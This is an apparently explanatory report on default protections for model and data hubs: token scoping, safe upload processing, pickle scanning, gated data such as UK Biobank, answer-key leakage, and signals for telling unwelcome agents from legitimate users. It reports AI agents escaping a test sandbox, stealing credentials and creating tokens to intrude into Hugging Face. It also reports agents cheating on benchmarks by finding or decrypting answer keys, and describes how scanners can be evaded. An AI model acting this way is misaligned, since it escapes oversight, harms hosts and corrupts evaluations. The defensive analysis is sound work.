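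3. The hub checks the signature and compares the statement with what the publisher registered.
4. The hub gives the job a token that expires soon afterwards and works only for that repository.

The same approach might have helped inside Hugging Face. Tailscale, which provides private networks for businesses, confirmed that an agent stole one of its keys at Hugging Face and used it in the July intrusion. The company wrote that short-lived identity checks of this kind, network logs and safer defaults could have reduced the risk. Tailscale sells these features, but its conclusion fits the attack, in which stolen credentials gave access to one system after another.

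Publishing without a stored key moves some of the risk to the build system. Anyone who can change a build job's instructions can make it publish whatever they like, and the hub will accept the job's identity as valid. Ayrey's scan found 349 working GitHub tokens, 130 of which gave enough access to rewrite such instructions. A project that has removed every Hugging Face token from its files could therefore still lose control of its models through a leaked GitHub token, which only GitHub can revoke.

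## How should hubs protect gated data and process uploads by default?

A hub that revokes every leaked token still has to accept files from strangers. Anyone with an account can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, and in July 2026 agents used an upload to get into the company's servers. Restricted data can also leak without a break-in, when an approved user copies it somewhere public.

### Why hubs open files they haven't checked

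Hubs open datasets so that visitors can preview and search them, and may convert them to a common format so that programs can read one part without downloading the rest. Even a malware scan has to read the file. This processing runs automatically on the hub's own servers, usually before any person has looked at the upload. Storing each upload unopened and returning it unchanged would be safer but much less useful.

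Opening a file is dangerous when its contents can run as code on the server. According to Hugging Face, the July attack exploited two weaknesses of this kind. One was in a feature that let a dataset supply its own loading code. The other let text in a dataset's configuration file, which should have contained only settings, run as code.

Four defaults would limit the harm from a malicious upload:

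- **Run no code from the upload.** The hub reads only formats that its own software understands, and treats settings as plain text. A dataset that needs its own loading code gets no preview until its owner converts it.
- **Use an isolated worker for each job.** A worker processes one dataset, with no access to other users' files, and the hub then erases it.
- **Keep no lasting credentials on the worker.** The worker gets a pass that lets it read one dataset and save one preview, and the pass expires within minutes.
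- **Block outbound network traffic.** Code that takes over the worker can't send data out or fetch new instructions.

The first default would have closed both routes the agents used in July. The other three are for flaws nobody has found yet. In July, the agents would have had little to collect from a worker with no lasting credentials, and a network block would have cut off the commands they relayed through public web services.

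A hub shouldn't rely on isolation alone, because these agents had already escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment. The hub should also make all four protections mandatory, because a user who switched one off would put everyone else's data at risk, and few users would have a good reason to do so.

These protections have drawbacks. Starting a new worker for every job takes more computing power than reusing one. A worker without network access also can't fetch the images for datasets that consist largely of links to images on other websites. The hub could have a separate service download those images and pass them to the worker, or leave them out of the preview.

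Hugging Face's July list of repairs doesn't include separate workers for each job or limits on outbound traffic, so it is unclear how well the company could contain another unknown flaw.

### What the malware and pickle scans catch

Hugging Face's file scans mainly protect people who download models. The biggest concern is pickle, the default format for models made with PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle file is a list of instructions that a computer follows to rebuild an object. These instructions can import functions from software on the computer and run them. An attacker can therefore make a file that runs a harmful program and then loads the model normally, so the user may notice nothing wrong. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) warns that pickle files also endanger the companies that host models.

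Hugging Face checks every file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that doesn't cover pickle attacks. A second scan lists the functions a pickle file would import, without running the file, and highlights any that look suspicious. The company warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user. Two security firms, JFrog and Protect AI, also provide scanners for the hub.

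The pickle scan uses a program called PickleScan. In CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*, a researcher at the security firm ReversingLabs says that PickleScan works from a blacklist of dangerous functions. An attacker who finds a harmful function that isn't on the list may get past the scan. PickleScan is also public, so an agent could test a malicious file against it and keep changing the file until it passes.

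*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compared several scanners on 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones. PickleScan missed 5 malicious files and wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones. Some of the attacks it missed used functions outside its blacklist, and others hid one pickle inside another.

That is a good detection rate, but the false alarms would be a serious problem if the hub blocked every flagged file. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 pickle files were malicious. At the rates in this test, PickleScan would catch about 94 of them and wrongly flag more than 6,300 harmless files, so only about one flagged file in 70 would be dangerous. A warning is therefore more reasonable than a block, although a program that downloads the model may never display the warning.

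The same study tested ModelShield, which runs each file and watches what it does. It raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the 84 malicious files. Some of the attacks needed software that the test machine didn't have, and others worked only on Windows. A hub could use a scanner like this to confirm PickleScan's warnings, but a file that does nothing harmful during the test may still be dangerous elsewhere.

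These tests use small collections of known attacks. Even the benchmark in *DITTO* (2026) has only 92 malicious models among its 1,051 pickle models. Scanners will probably do worse against attacks designed to evade them.

Some of Hugging Face's labels have also been misleading. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the hub displayed the most severe result from any of its scanners. One scanner could therefore catch what another missed, but a false alarm from one scanner could also get a harmless model labelled "Unsafe". None of the scanners supported a format called Skops, yet the hub labelled two malicious Skops files "Safe". Hubs should label a file "not checked" if none of their scanners can read it.

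Hugging Face says that scans can also take a few minutes, and that a file with no label may not have finished scanning. Even a short delay matters, because automated systems downloaded Claude's malicious PyPI package within an hour. A hub could hold new files back until the scans finish.

A safer file format would give more protection than a better scanner. Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format that stores a model's numbers without executable code. A hub could convert pickle models to safetensors on an isolated worker and serve the converted copy by default, while keeping the original for users who ask for it. This wouldn't work for every model. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that the code inside model files isn't always malicious, and some models may need theirs.

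### What a gate checks

On Hugging Face, a gate with automatic or manual approval controls who can read a dataset, which scanning doesn't do. Some scientific collections also check each applicant's identity and institution.

Automatic approval does little to stop an agent that can open its own account, as Claude Mythos 5 did on PyPI. The gate's record of who downloaded the files may also contain false details.

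Manual approval lets a person refuse a request, but that person may know only what the applicant has written, and an agent can write a convincing request. A university lab that receives hundreds of requests is unlikely to call each applicant's employer.

Identity-checked access is much stricter. NIHR BioResource (2026), which manages a British collection of volunteers' health data, examines the proposed project, the researchers, their institution and the risk that someone could identify a participant. It also considers how much data the researchers have asked for and supplies only the minimum they need. On Hugging Face, by contrast, a user who gets through a dataset's gate can download all of it. A hub could copy the NIHR's approach with fairly little effort by letting owners approve access to individual files.

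### How UK Biobank's data got out

UK Biobank shows that data sharing can go wrong even with careful approval. It holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. Researchers apply with a specific project, their institutions sign a contract, and UK Biobank removes names and other direct identifiers before sharing the data. From 2012, approved researchers could download the data to their own computers.

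Scientific journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers mistakenly uploaded UK Biobank participants' data to GitHub along with the code. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that the charity had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*, one dataset contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people.

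UK Biobank's chief executive told participants in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that there was no evidence of anyone being identified against their will in 14 years of sharing data. That is reassuring, but UK Biobank might not find out if someone privately identified a participant.

Since 2024, UK Biobank has required most approved researchers to analyse its data on its own online platform. The rules let them download their results but not participants' records. But UK Biobank did not check what was in the files they downloaded.

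In April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese shopping site. The charity found three listings. A government minister, quoted by DW, told Parliament that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, removed the listings, apparently before anyone bought the data.

UK Biobank's investigation (2026) traced the listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two of the three cases, the person who took the data wasn't registered on the project and had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank had approved the account holder, but its platform couldn't detect that somebody else was logged in. A hub would have the same problem with an agent using a borrowed token.

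Withdrawing access doesn't retrieve the copies people already have. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the 2024 change, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it. On Hugging Face, too, withdrawing a user's access only prevents further downloads.

UK Biobank closed its platform in April and decided not to reopen it until it could check what researchers take out. It estimates that checking by hand would take about 80 full-time staff, because nearly 5,000 researchers use the platform each month. It is developing an automated system instead. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in phases, with stricter checks on researchers and institutions and closer monitoring.

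Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight has to continue after the initial approval. The most practical way for a hub to do this is to search for copies. UK Biobank now scans public code sites every day for misplaced data. Hugging Face could similarly compare new public uploads with the gated datasets it hosts and delay close matches until the original owner has seen them. Someone could evade this check by rearranging the data, but the check would catch many careless copies.

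### Should any data be gated from the start?

Hubs should not gate most datasets by default. People usually publish a dataset because they want others to use it, and many owners would never answer access requests, which would shut out honest users indefinitely.

Medical records and genetic data about individual people are the best candidates for an exception, because the patients have no say in the hub's settings. The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) already sets expectations for how organisations make genetic data available to approved users.

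A hub could ask each uploader whether a dataset contains records about individual patients. If so, the dataset would start behind a gate with manual approval. The owner could remove the gate after confirming that the patients had agreed to publication or that the records were artificial.

This question would not have prevented the GitHub leaks, because those researchers didn't realise they were uploading patients' data. The hub would also need to look for warning signs, such as a large table of diagnosis codes and dates, and ask the uploader about them. GitHub has no dataset gates, but it could keep the upload private until the uploader answers. Nobody seems to have measured how many false alarms such a check would raise, so a hub should try it on a small share of uploads first.

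### How often search agents find test answers

An answer key is unusual because a single leak can spoil it for everybody. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI search agents found test answers on Hugging Face. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, gave three Perplexity agents the questions from three well-known tests and recorded every web page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if one of those pages was a Hugging Face copy of the test.

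| Test | Share of questions contaminated, across the three agents |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 expert questions | 3.4% |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 1.9% to 4.2% |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 1.0% to 1.2% |

In some cases, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset and submitted that instead. On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents did better on contaminated questions than on the rest, one by more than 10 percentage points and the other by more than 20.

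The contaminated questions might have been easier, so the researchers blocked Hugging Face and gave the agents the same questions again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%, which is good evidence that the copies had helped the agents. These questions were a small part of each test, so the effect on an overall score would be less than one percentage point, but that can still change the ranking of the leading models on a difficult test.

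The results may not apply to every agent. Han and colleagues also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the dataset previews. But the researchers counted only Hugging Face pages with the test's name in the address, so they would have missed answers on other sites.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider search, covering six sets of medical questions. Answers turned up on exam-preparation sites, forums and other pages. For one older test, the agent could find answers online to nearly a quarter of the questions. The leaks raised scores by up to 4%. A hub can remove copies from its own site, but that won't protect a test whose answers are already on many other sites.

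Agents also look up solutions to practical tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, reviewed records of its own tests and found that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 had sometimes looked up published solutions to hacking challenges online. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its tests, but attempts were much more common.

### Why one open copy defeats a gate

Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were gated on Hugging Face. The agents in Han and colleagues' study didn't need to get past the gates, because other users had uploaded ungated copies.

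A popular test has many approved users, and any of them can post a copy. If 1,000 people have access and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is about 63%. Approving people more carefully reduces the risk, but it still grows with every new user. Han and colleagues asked for several of the copies they found to be removed or gated. A hub that automatically compared new uploads with its gated tests could find such copies sooner.

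### Encryption, marker strings and private scoring

Test makers can also protect answers by putting a unique string, often called a canary, in every file. AI developers can search their training data for the string and remove any files that contain it. This helps honest developers avoid training on the test by accident. A canary doesn't stop an agent from reading the file, and it works only if every copy keeps the string. Han and colleagues found copies on Hugging Face from which someone had removed it.

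Encryption keeps search engines and ordinary readers from understanding the answers, but anyone running the test needs a way to decrypt them. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records a case, reported by Anthropic in March, in which the model recognised that it was taking a web-search test called BrowseComp and decrypted the answers.

The effect on the model's score was small. Anthropic later found 11 unintended solutions in the version of the test that used several agents together. When it removed the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 of the 11 right, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. But the case shows that encryption won't keep out a capable agent that can find the key. Encryption works much better if the owner never publishes the key or stores it on the hub, because a break-in at the hub would then yield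 only encrypted files.

Private scoring gives the strongest protection because users never receive the answers, which leaves no downloaded file for them to copy or for an agent to find. A lab sends its model's responses to a server, which compares them with the answer key and returns a score. A hub that hosts leaderboards could offer this by default for new tests.

Scores can leak the answers. If a lab changes one response and the score goes up, it has learned the right answer to that question. With four choices for each question, an agent with enough attempts could work out the whole answer key this way. The server should limit the number of attempts and return rounded scores.

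Private scoring also makes a test harder to check, because outside researchers can't spot a wrong answer in a key they can't see. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* notes that reviewers detect cheating more reliably when they have the intended solutions. It suggests that test makers consider sharing solutions only on request, which would let a few trusted reviewers see them.

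A score can mislead even when the answers are kept private. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes five ways that information about a test can reach a model, and argues that withholding the test reliably blocks only one of them. For example, a model may have trained on the published medical reports that a secret question is based on. A model may also get hold of the answers during the test, as Claude did on BrowseComp, so labs need to check the records of each run, which the hub can't do for them.

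### Which defaults should come first?

The following order gives priority to protections that have good evidence behind them and don't interrupt ordinary users.

1. **The hub's internal data:** process every upload without running its code, on an isolated worker with no lasting credentials or outbound network access. The July intrusion is strong evidence that uploads are a dangerous route, although a single incident can't show how much each limit would have helped.
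2. **Access keys:** revoke the hub's own tokens as soon as a scan finds them in public files. Both Ayrey's scan and OpenAI's agents found working tokens in public places.
3. **Answer keys:** keep answers private from the start and offer private scoring. Han and colleagues' blocking experiment is good evidence that open copies raise scores, and the copies they found had got around existing gates. The case for private scoring itself comes from how it works, since neither they nor Wang and colleagues tested it.
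4. **Patient records and genetic data:** start with a gate and manual approval, and search new uploads for copies. UK Biobank's experience supports the search more strongly than the gate, because its data escaped through approved projects.
5. **Private repositories:** give new tokens access to one repository unless the user asks for more. This limits what a stolen token can open, but it wouldn't have protected the private test files taken in July, because the agents had made their own token.
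6. **Other gated datasets:** let owners decide whether to add a gate, but start new gates on manual approval. There is little direct evidence on how much this would help, but it would match what many owners probably expect of a gate.

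## Can a hub tell an unwelcome agent from a legitimate user?

Token limits, upload checks and gates mostly treat every visitor alike. A hub that could recognise unwelcome agents could stop only those. To do so, it would have to distinguish straying agents and attackers' agents from the delegated agents that users send on ordinary work. Most of the available signals only help identify whether a visitor is a program, which is easier to determine. That may be enough for a news site whose owner wants human readers, but it helps very little on a hub, where programs do much of the legitimate downloading.

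### Asking programs to stay away

The weakest signal is robots.txt, a file that a website's owner can publish asking programs to avoid certain pages and to wait a set time between requests. A program that ignores the file can still fetch the pages. Cloudflare (2026), a company that many websites use to filter their traffic, describes the file's entries as preferences rather than blocks.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how far bots comply with robots.txt by testing several versions of the file on a real site. It scored each type of bot from 0 to 1, where 1 is full compliance. The results below are for AI search crawlers, which collect pages so that an AI service can answer questions from them.

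| Rule in robots.txt | Compliance by AI search crawlers |
|---|---|
| Wait 30 seconds between pages | 0.895 |
| Visit only certain pages | 0.673 |
| Visit no pages | 0.348 |

The first score probably overstates the crawlers' compliance, because a bot that visits only occasionally will leave 30-second gaps whether or not it follows the rule. The researchers therefore also measured how often bots left such gaps before the rule existed. The score for the strictest rule was the lowest, and it matters most to an owner who wants to keep programs out.

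*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready online shops are for AI agents, cites work by Liu and colleagues that found the same pattern, as well as network data in which crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable compliance rate for 2026, so it is unclear whether these newer crawlers follow robots.txt any better. Their operators could argue that the file is meant for programs that index whole sites, not for fetching one page because a person asked about it.

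A hub shouldn't rely on robots.txt to protect restricted data. Anyone can read the file, so listing sensitive addresses there would help an intruder find them.

### Names, addresses and behaviour

Most programs send a name with each request, in a field called the user agent. The labels that Hugging Face's library adds for coding agents are a similar self-description. A program can send any name, including another program's. *Get In, Decide, Prove* describes an open-source auditing tool that fetches a shop's pages under the names of several AI agents and compares the results with what a browser gets.

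Honest agents may also have a reason to look like browsers. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, give the example of an agent that runs Chromium, the software behind the Chrome browser, and identifies itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

A network address is harder to fake, because the site sends its reply there. Some AI companies publish the addresses their agents use, so a site can check requests against the list. But many agents run on rented cloud servers, where the cloud company owns the address and it may keep a bad reputation from an earlier customer. A coding agent on a researcher's laptop has the same address as the researcher. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents relayed some of their traffic through an account on another service, which would have hidden where it came from.

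Behaviour is usually better evidence. *Get In, Decide, Prove* cites research which found that sites can distinguish browsing agents from people by how they behave. A hub can also compare an account's activity with its history. If an account has read two repositories a week for a year and suddenly lists every private repository it can open, the hub has good reason to look more closely. But the user may have asked an agent to tidy up old projects, and the change in behaviour doesn't show whether the user wanted it.

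Human-verification tests, such as picture puzzles, no longer reliably exclude agents.

### One signed request, step by step

A cryptographic signature is the strongest of these signals, because a program can't produce one without the right key. Web Bot Auth is a proposal for agents to sign their requests this way. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the main draft. Since 1 September 2026 it has been a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, but it is not yet a standard.

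Suppose a made-up company called Example AI runs an agent that wants to read a dataset's page on a hub.

1. Example AI creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key for its agent's software to sign with, and publishes the public key in a directory at a web address it controls.
2. The agent prepares its request and signs some of the details. At a minimum, these are the hub's domain name, the address of Example AI's directory, the times when the signature begins and expires, an identifier for the key, and a tag marking the signature as Web Bot Auth.
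3. The agent sends the request with three extra fields, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the directory's address.
4. The hub fetches the public key from the directory, unless it already has a copy from an earlier request.
5. The hub uses the public key to check that the signature matches the request and hasn't expired. If it can't reach the directory, it should record the request as unverified, which is different from invalid.
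6. The hub applies its own rules for visitors from Example AI's address. It might allow the request, limit how many more the agent can make, or refuse it.

A hub that receives an unsigned request can refuse it and ask for a signature.

### What a valid signature leaves open

According to Meunier and Major, the hub has learned only that somebody with a key published at Example AI's address signed the message. The hub still doesn't know who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission to read the file.

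An attacker can therefore register a web address, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. If the hub blocks that address, the attacker can set up another. The draft is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests" and isn't designed to stop anyone from switching identities.

Signatures don't replace access tokens either. The draft doesn't cover proving who a user is or what the user has asked an agent to do. If Example AI's agent strays from its task, finds a token belonging to its user's colleague and uses it, the request will have both a valid signature and a valid token.

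Someone could also copy a signature and reuse it. The draft recommends that signatures last no more than 24 hours. If an agent signs only the minimum, anyone who sees the signature can attach it to a different request to the same hub until it expires, even a request for another file. An agent can prevent much of this by also signing the file's path and the type of request. The hub can also require a number that works only once, but must then track which numbers visitors have used.

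Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, told an IETF mailing list in October 2025 that he and his colleague Jonathan Hoyland feared the mechanism might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection, but the September 2026 draft doesn't require this.

Even so, signatures might have helped in July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. If every request from OpenAI's tests had carried a signature, Hugging Face could have contacted the company several days earlier. But the agents had found a way onto the internet that OpenAI hadn't intended, and their requests might well have bypassed whatever system added the signatures. Signatures are mainly useful to a hub for identifying whom to call about a straying agent, and they do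 little to reveal an attacker.

### How many false alarms would a good detector raise?

A hub could combine all these signals in a detector that flags suspicious requests. Detection would still be difficult because unwelcome requests are probably a tiny share of the total.

A hypothetical hub receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them unwelcome. Its detector catches 99% of the unwelcome requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

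- Of the 100 unwelcome requests, it flags 99.
- Of the 9,999,900 legitimate requests, it flags about 10,000.

About one flagged request in 102 is unwelcome. If the hub blocked everything the detector flagged, it would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate requests a day to stop 99 unwelcome ones. If staff spent five minutes checking each alert, one day's alerts would take about 840 hours, a full day's work for more than 100 people.

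Catching the last unwelcome request would hardly change these figures. But if the false-alarm rate fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the detector would wrongly flag only about 100 legitimate requests, and roughly half its alerts would be correct.

A hub can reduce false alarms by requiring two signals. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, about 98 unwelcome requests and only 10 legitimate ones would fail both. Real signals are rarely so independent. A researcher who starts a large training job on a new cloud server will have an unfamiliar address, an unusual number of downloads and odd working hours all at once.

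A hub can also judge a whole run instead of each request alone. A single request to read a file might look normal even when the hundred requests before it make the intention fairly clear. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion by combining several signals.

The accuracy a hub needs depends on what it does with an alert. It can tolerate 10,000 false alarms a day if each one only adds a line to a log, but not if each one cancels somebody's training job.

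### Cloudflare's default block

Cloudflare, whose network is used by more than 20% of web domains, has tried restricting visitors by type. On 1 July 2025, it announced that it would block AI crawlers by default on new sites unless they paid for the content they took, though site owners could still let them in. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare blocks AI crawlers by default, letting sites choose what gets scraped* called Cloudflare the first major internet infrastructure company to do this.

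The reason was mainly economic. Search engines had always copied websites, but they sent readers to those sites. Cloudflare argued that AI companies were taking the same content and sending almost no readers in return.

Cloudflare's "Block AI bots" setting applied only to crawlers whose sole purpose was to collect training data. A crawler that gathered pages for both search and training, such as Google's, was still allowed.

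Cloudflare reviewed the policy a year later but gave no figures for how much crawling it had prevented or how much site owners had earned. The company described some problems. If a search company used one crawler for both search and AI training, a small site had to let it train on its pages or risk disappearing from its search results. This favoured established search companies and gave newer ones a reason to disguise their crawlers. Many owners also wanted a less drastic option than blocking every program.

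On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare began letting site owners set separate rules for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. Since 15 September, its defaults for new domains have allowed search crawlers on all pages and blocked training crawlers and agents on pages with ads, because an ad suggests that the owner wants a person to see the page. Crawlers with several purposes must now satisfy the rule for each, so owners who block training also block Google's crawler unless they opt out.

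This default probably matches what many publishers want, but it is not designed to identify bad behaviour. Cloudflare's "agent" category consists of delegated agents, which are programs that act for a person, often while that person waits. The block on pages with ads applies to them however well they behave.

The system also gives Cloudflare a lot of power. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default, so an operator that loses its verified status loses access to a large part of the web. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, because it runs a marketplace where crawlers pay for access. It acknowledges that a system based on known operators may not suit people who can't risk being identifiable. On a hub, these might include independent researchers who run an openly available model on their own computers.

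### Hubs that invite agents

Cloudflare's reasoning about ads suggests a different default for hubs. Publishers put models and datasets on Hugging Face so that other people's programs can download them, which doesn't require anyone to view the page. Hugging Face and GitHub also invite agents to use the hubs' own tools.

An agent that reads a private file through these tools needs a token, which the hub can trace to an account, limit and cancel. If a hub blocked agents by name, some would probably return disguised as ordinary browsers, and the hub would then know less about its visitors. Cloudflare feared that newer search companies would do the same.

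Hubs can also build safe defaults into their official tools, such as GitHub's block on uploads that contain keys. Inviting agents to use these tools won't make every agent identifiable, and many requests through Hugging Face's library come from tools with no registered name.

### Does a user's agent count as the user?

A hub that knows a request comes from a particular user's agent still has to decide whether the user's permission is enough. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting over this question in US courts since November 2025.

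Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon objected that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent and that its visits broke Amazon's terms of service. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) quotes Perplexity's reply that applying the CFAA here would be an "alarming expansion" of a law meant for break-ins.

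An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the user, blocked by the platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit appeals court let Facebook withdraw an outside company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. In the court's view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's.

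The Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next step. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly, so the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

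In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) quotes the judges describing the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's argument could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for using an agent. The EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity's position in court, welcomed the decision.

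The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws. Cooley notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose maker contacts the website directly. Amazon can still set terms of service for its users and sue under other laws.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left in place its ruling against Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, although Meta had said that Muse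 can't see passwords. The courts have not finally decided what a website's terms can require of a user's agent.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, warns that if every website could turn its preferences into binding law, people might break the law just by not checking the terms of each site they visit. But he also thinks websites need some legal power to keep out hostile visitors, and Amazon had made its wishes clear.

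The August ruling fits a coding agent that runs on a user's laptop with the user's token. It fits less well an agent that runs on a lab's servers and contacts the hub directly. It would probably do little to help a lab whose agents strayed during a test, because no outside user had sent them.

The owner of a gated dataset approves a particular person, sometimes after checking that person's project. Many agents send what they read to an AI company's servers, as Comet's assistant does with screenshots. If an approved researcher asks such an agent to analyse patient records, some of the records may go to a company the owner never approved. The researcher can't consent to that on behalf of the owner or the patients.

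A hub could reasonably treat an agent as its user by default for public files and the user's own repositories, and let owners of gated datasets decide whether agents may read them. The hub could state the owner's decision on the access form. It often couldn't detect users who ignored the rule, but honest users would know about it, and the owner could withdraw access from anyone found breaking it.

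### When to restrict the visitor and when to restrict the action

A hub can sensibly treat types of visitor differently when a wrong guess does little harm. For instance, it could let agents with valid signatures download public files faster than anonymous programs. This would give honest operators a reason to identify themselves, while an attacker who signed would get faster downloads of public files.

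Restricted data needs limits on what any visitor can do. A scoped token sets those limits without the hub having to guess who is using it, so it avoids the false alarms a detector would cause. The limits will still interfere with some legitimate work, but users can see in advance that a job needs more access and ask for it, whereas they can't predict when a detector will stop them by mistake.

| Request | Suggested default | Does the type of visitor matter? |
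|---|---|---|
| Read a public file | Allow it, with faster downloads for signed agents | Only for speed |
| Read a private file | Allow only what the token covers | No |
| Download a gated dataset | Follow the owner's rule on agents, and tell the account holder about unusually large downloads | Yes, if the owner excludes agents |
| Create a broader token or switch off a protection | Require the account holder to log in again and confirm | No |

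The user has to confirm a broader token somewhere the agent can't reach. If the hub emails a code, an agent that can read the user's email can enter it. Physical security keys that the user must touch are much safer, though they cost money and people lose them.

Hubs still need detectors, because token limits don't help if intruders can make their own tokens, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A hub should respond to most alerts with a step that a legitimate user can easily reverse, such as pausing a large download until the account holder confirms it. It should revoke tokens automatically only when a mistake is very unlikely, such as when it finds tokens it issued in public files.

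## What do protective defaults cost, and who pays?

Many protections burden some people to benefit others. When a hub pauses a large download until the account holder confirms it, the hub has to build and run the check, and the user has to wait. If the download contains patient records, the check protects the patients without requiring anything from them. Leaving it out saves the hub money and the user time but leaves the patients at risk.

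| Who | Cost when protections are on | Risk when protections are off |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | Engineers, computing power, help for users who are locked out | Break-ins and emergency repairs |
| Volunteer maintainers and small publishers | Unpaid time approving releases and access requests | Thieves taking over their projects |
| Researchers without an institution | Refusals from owners who want an employer to vouch for them | Theft of private work, with no security team to notice |
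| Users of legitimate automation | Delayed or failed jobs | Downloading a package or model that an intruder has altered |
| Labs | Agents that can't finish some tasks | Investigations and repairs after an agent strays |
| People whose data or keys others copied | Usually nothing | Loss of privacy, and bills run up with stolen keys |

### What hubs spend

Scanning for keys seems to be cheap. According to Ayrey, Truffle Security's scan of 7.6 petabytes cost less than a thief could spend in one month with a single top-tier key from an AI company. The largest monthly limit in that comparison is $200,000, so the scan must have cost less than that.

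Hugging Face can probably afford such a sum. In September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. Repeating the scan every year would take less than 0.2% of that revenue. It would cost more to also scan models, apps and private repositories, or to run each upload on its own isolated worker. No hub seems to have published a price for running uploads that way.

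At nonprofit hubs, staff are often scarcer than computing power. According to OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026), package registries, the hubs that distribute software, depend on donated computing and on teams that often have just two or three people. Between January and mid-September 2026, registries faced 1.8 million malicious packages that people had to analyze and remove, more than in all of 2025.

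A default that takes little computing power can still take a lot of staff time. After PyPI introduced its login requirement, someone had to help people who had lost their phones, and on a team of three, that person may also be the one who removes malware.

### Unpaid work, refusals and failed jobs

Protective defaults take up volunteers' time. A maintainer of ten packages, each with a weekly release, would spend about 17 hours a year on approvals if each took two minutes under a system like npm's staged publishing. Unlike a company's employee, a volunteer would do this work unpaid, in their free time. A small university group that approves requests for a gated dataset by hand also has to find the time, and may stop answering them.

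Protective defaults can also exclude researchers without an institution. British health data collections examine an applicant's institution as well as the project, and owners of gated datasets on Hugging Face may do the same informally. Someone between jobs can be refused for reasons unrelated to how they would use the data. If the study never happens as a result, the hub has no record of the loss. Owners could accept other evidence, such as published work or a referee who knows the applicant.

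Protective defaults harm users of legitimate automation mainly by stopping their work. Research repositories, which store papers and data for universities, have already had this problem. Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories* reports that some repositories restricted automated access to protect themselves from crawlers and accidentally blocked services that index papers and help people find them.

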